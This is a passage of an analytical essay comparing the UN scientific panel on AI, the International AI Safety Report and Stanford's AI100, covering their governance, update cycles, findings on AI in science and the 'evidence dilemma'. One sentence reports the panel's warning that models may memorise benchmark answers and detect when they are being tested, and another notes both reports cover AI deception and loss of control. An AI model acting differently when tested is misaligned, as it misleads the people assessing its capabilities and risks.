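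The panel's rules on independence are fairly strict. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their term, though a disclosed conflict doesn't automatically exclude anyone. The UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help for the first report. Governments have one means of influence over the panel, since the General Assembly may decide in its 2027 review whether the arrangement continues.

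### What the panel found about science

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The panel had first met on 3 March, and its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They describe the report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. Not requiring full endorsement helped them finish in four months, but readers can't tell which findings some members doubted.

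The panel relies mainly on benchmarks to assess AI's scientific ability. The best models correctly answered about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, up from 36% in 2023. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel warns that models may have memorised answers and may detect when they are being tested.

Its findings on the use of AI in research are more cautious. The clearest gains come from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which more than three million researchers now use. In some settings, AI has cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60%. The panel adds that such gains depend on how people design the task and check the output.

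In the body of the report, the panel writes twice that self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses experiments and machines carry them out, have produced more than ten times as much data in materials research. In the executive summary, the panel describes this as a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery. The difference would matter to a funder deciding whether to buy the equipment, because a laboratory could easily collect ten times as much data without finding ten times as many useful materials.

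Journalists can remove further qualifications. The UN panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Reuters reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (The Straits Times) that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling at that rate, but did not mention software. A chemist who read only the news story might expect the same progress in chemistry.

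On misuse, the panel writes that studies show AI gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, and that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It gives no reference for the first claim. Active Site's trial found no clear benefit for novices across its three laboratory tasks, while the computer-based study found a large one. The panel's wording fits the computer-based study much better, so a biosecurity officer would need to know which studies the panel meant.

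The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due before a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, describes that report as the first comprehensive assessment. Until then, the panel can publish shorter thematic briefs. Its suggested subjects include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not the use of AI in research.

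### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The series began with an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full report followed in January 2025. The second came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

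Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it, in these steps:

1. The writers gather published research up to a cut-off date and draft the chapters.
2. Specialists in each subject review the early drafts.
3. The writers combine the chapters, and three groups review the whole text. These are an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
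4. The writers decide which comments to accept.

Governments support *International AI Safety Report 2026* and can comment on it, but they can't veto any of its text. The report lists nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The 29 include China but not the United States. The American government's distance from both assessments is awkward because American companies hold much of the unpublished evidence.

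Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition. They can correct technical mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products. The writers have interests too. Richard Moulange, for example, belongs to the report's writing group and co-wrote the risk index of biological tools, which the report cites. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge the evidence often produced it.

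The 2026 edition narrows the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced general-purpose models. Partly to complement the UN panel, it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. It adds scenarios for 2030 from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

### Updates between editions

The 2026 edition appeared in February and covers research published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old. Active Site published its trial later that month, too late to be included.

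Some of the edition's figures also became outdated quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete at about half an hour. By May, METR had measured just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview at an 80% success rate. The figures are comparable only if "reliably" means a success rate of about 80%, but the gap would still be large if the two thresholds matched much more loosely.

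One report a year had already proved too infrequent. The first *Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained that important changes could now happen within months or even weeks. Released in October 2025, it was shorter than the annual report and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. A *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

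The first update is useful for following AI in research because it describes how scientists use AI as well as how AI scores on tests. Bengio and colleagues found that scientists were using AI to improve algorithms, compile literature reviews and help design laboratory protocols, especially in computer science and the life sciences. They described the evidence as preliminary and the tools as complements to human researchers. They also reported a top score of about 26% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025. The UN panel reported its figure of 45% less than a year later.

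Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has a new group of experts write a report every five years. The second edition came out in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT, so its description of current AI was badly out of date for most of the period it was meant to cover. The third edition is the 2026 report.

METR's task lengths give a rough idea of how much can change between reports. In the UN panel's chart, they have doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, a rate of about sixfold a year. Even at the slower long-term rate of doubling every 6.6 months, they would grow more than 500-fold in five years.

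| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | AI100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Stanford University |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Emerging risks of advanced general-purpose models | AI and its effects on society |
| Main rhythm | Yearly | Roughly yearly | Every five years |
| Between editions | Thematic briefs | Key Updates in October and November 2025 | None planned as part of the five-year cycle |

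A report published every five years can still be valuable for assessing slow changes, such as how AI has affected what universities teach or how young scientists learn their trade. But five years is far too long an interval for deciding which models need safeguards.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before it understands a risk may adopt rules that don't work or that do harm, but if it waits for firm evidence, the harm may already have happened. The Safety Report warns explicitly that early action can entrench ineffective measures, while the UN panel mostly stresses the danger of being late. Guterres said when he launched the panel's report that the harm from waiting was growing.

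In 2025, several AI companies couldn't rule out from their tests that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Active Site's later results don't make that a mistake, since the companies couldn't have known them and better models were only months away. But experts told NTI that such safeguards also hinder legitimate researchers.

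The dilemma is less severe when a decision is easy to reverse, as with the filters on a closed model. A funder could likewise try a rule on AI in one round of grants before making it permanent.

Collecting evidence early often requires fewer resources than any other action. Researchers could estimate how much text in biomedical papers was AI-written only because they had millions of papers from before ChatGPT for comparison. A university that wants to know whether AI affects how doctoral students learn laboratory skills needs to measure those skills before most students rely on AI. This will waste some staff time if AI turns out to do no harm, but without early measurements the university would have no baseline for detecting harm.

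The dilemma doesn't establish how much evidence is enough to act on. People can cite the danger of delay to argue for strict rules, or the danger of haste to argue against them. Neither expert group recommends policies, which makes their findings easier for governments to accept but leaves the required level of evidence undecided.

### One assessment or two

In 2024, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* for separate international assessments, because no single body could meet every need. A process that includes all governments has more legitimacy but tends to be slow and cautious. A small group of scientists can work faster and go deeper, but many countries will feel that it doesn't represent them. The researchers proposed that the UN lead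 a broad assessment and that independent scientists keep writing a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI.

Events have largely followed this plan, and the narrower scope of the 2026 Safety Report makes the division clearer. Having two reports also means that one could continue if governments stopped supporting the other.

The case against having two reports is that they duplicate work and compete for the same experts. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both the report and the panel cover deception by AI models, loss of control and cyberattacks. The United Nations answers that its panel fills a gap because it is permanent, global and purely scientific. This describes the panel's political role well, but the content still overlaps.

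The overlap also makes agreement between the reports less informative. The UN panel cites the Safety Report as a source for the evidence dilemma and for its concern about companies controlling safety tests. A point that appears in both reports may therefore reflect only one judgement. The groups could reduce this problem by citing the original studies and saying where they disagree with each other.

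Two reports seem worth the expense, because a single report would probably have to give up either speed or wide participation. The stronger objection is that both leave gaps in their coverage of how AI affects science. The Safety Report has no chapter on harm to science itself. In the UN panel's chapter on science, health, education and agriculture, only one of nine key points is mainly about scientific discovery, and it is about efficiency. Neither report examines invented references or overloaded reviewers in any depth, although these are among the easiest harms to measure.

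### What a laboratory or funder can use

The general parts of the reports are the most useful to a laboratory. They explain terms, show which claims have good evidence and give a safety officer an authoritative source to show a sceptical head of department. Funders can also turn the lists of evidence gaps into calls for research. For example, the UN panel says there is too little evidence on how much biological and chemical misuse actually occurs and on how well AI rules work.

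These reports are much less useful for particular decisions. Suppose a university group has built a model that predicts how proteins bind and is deciding whether to publish its weights. The Safety Report can cover the general risks of open weights, but not whether this model would help anyone do harm. To find that out, the group needs someone to test the model, or at least to rate it as RAND did with other biological tools.

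The reports also depend on tests that others choose to run and publish. The UN panel acknowledges that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data that developers share. It compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which are independently assessed. The agreements that gave outside evaluators more access to Anthropic and OpenAI came a few months later. If the evaluators publish their findings, the 2027 report will have better evidence, even if the panel runs no tests of its own.

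*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first Safety Report for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk, and points out that reliability is not the same as safety. In a laboratory, for example, software that plans chemical syntheses correctly every time is reliable, but it is unsafe if it does so for anyone who asks. Its safety depends on who can use it, who supervises them and which chemicals they can get from the stockroom. The 2026 edition includes a section on making society more resilient, but it is written for governments rather than for people who run laboratories.

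Studies of a single field come closer to what laboratories need because they can discuss that field's equipment, data and habits, which a report on all of AI has no room for. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists a 2025 study by the American academies on the benefits and biosecurity risks of AI in the life sciences. The academies also held a rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity in 2026. The chemical weapons treaty's scientific advisers did similar work for chemistry.

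National academies and learned societies could connect the two kinds of work. When a new international report comes out, a chemical society could ask a few members to write several pages on what it means for chemists, including which findings don't apply to them. For the UN panel's preliminary report, those members might have started with the self-driving laboratories and asked how many of the extra measurements had led to a material that people wanted to use.
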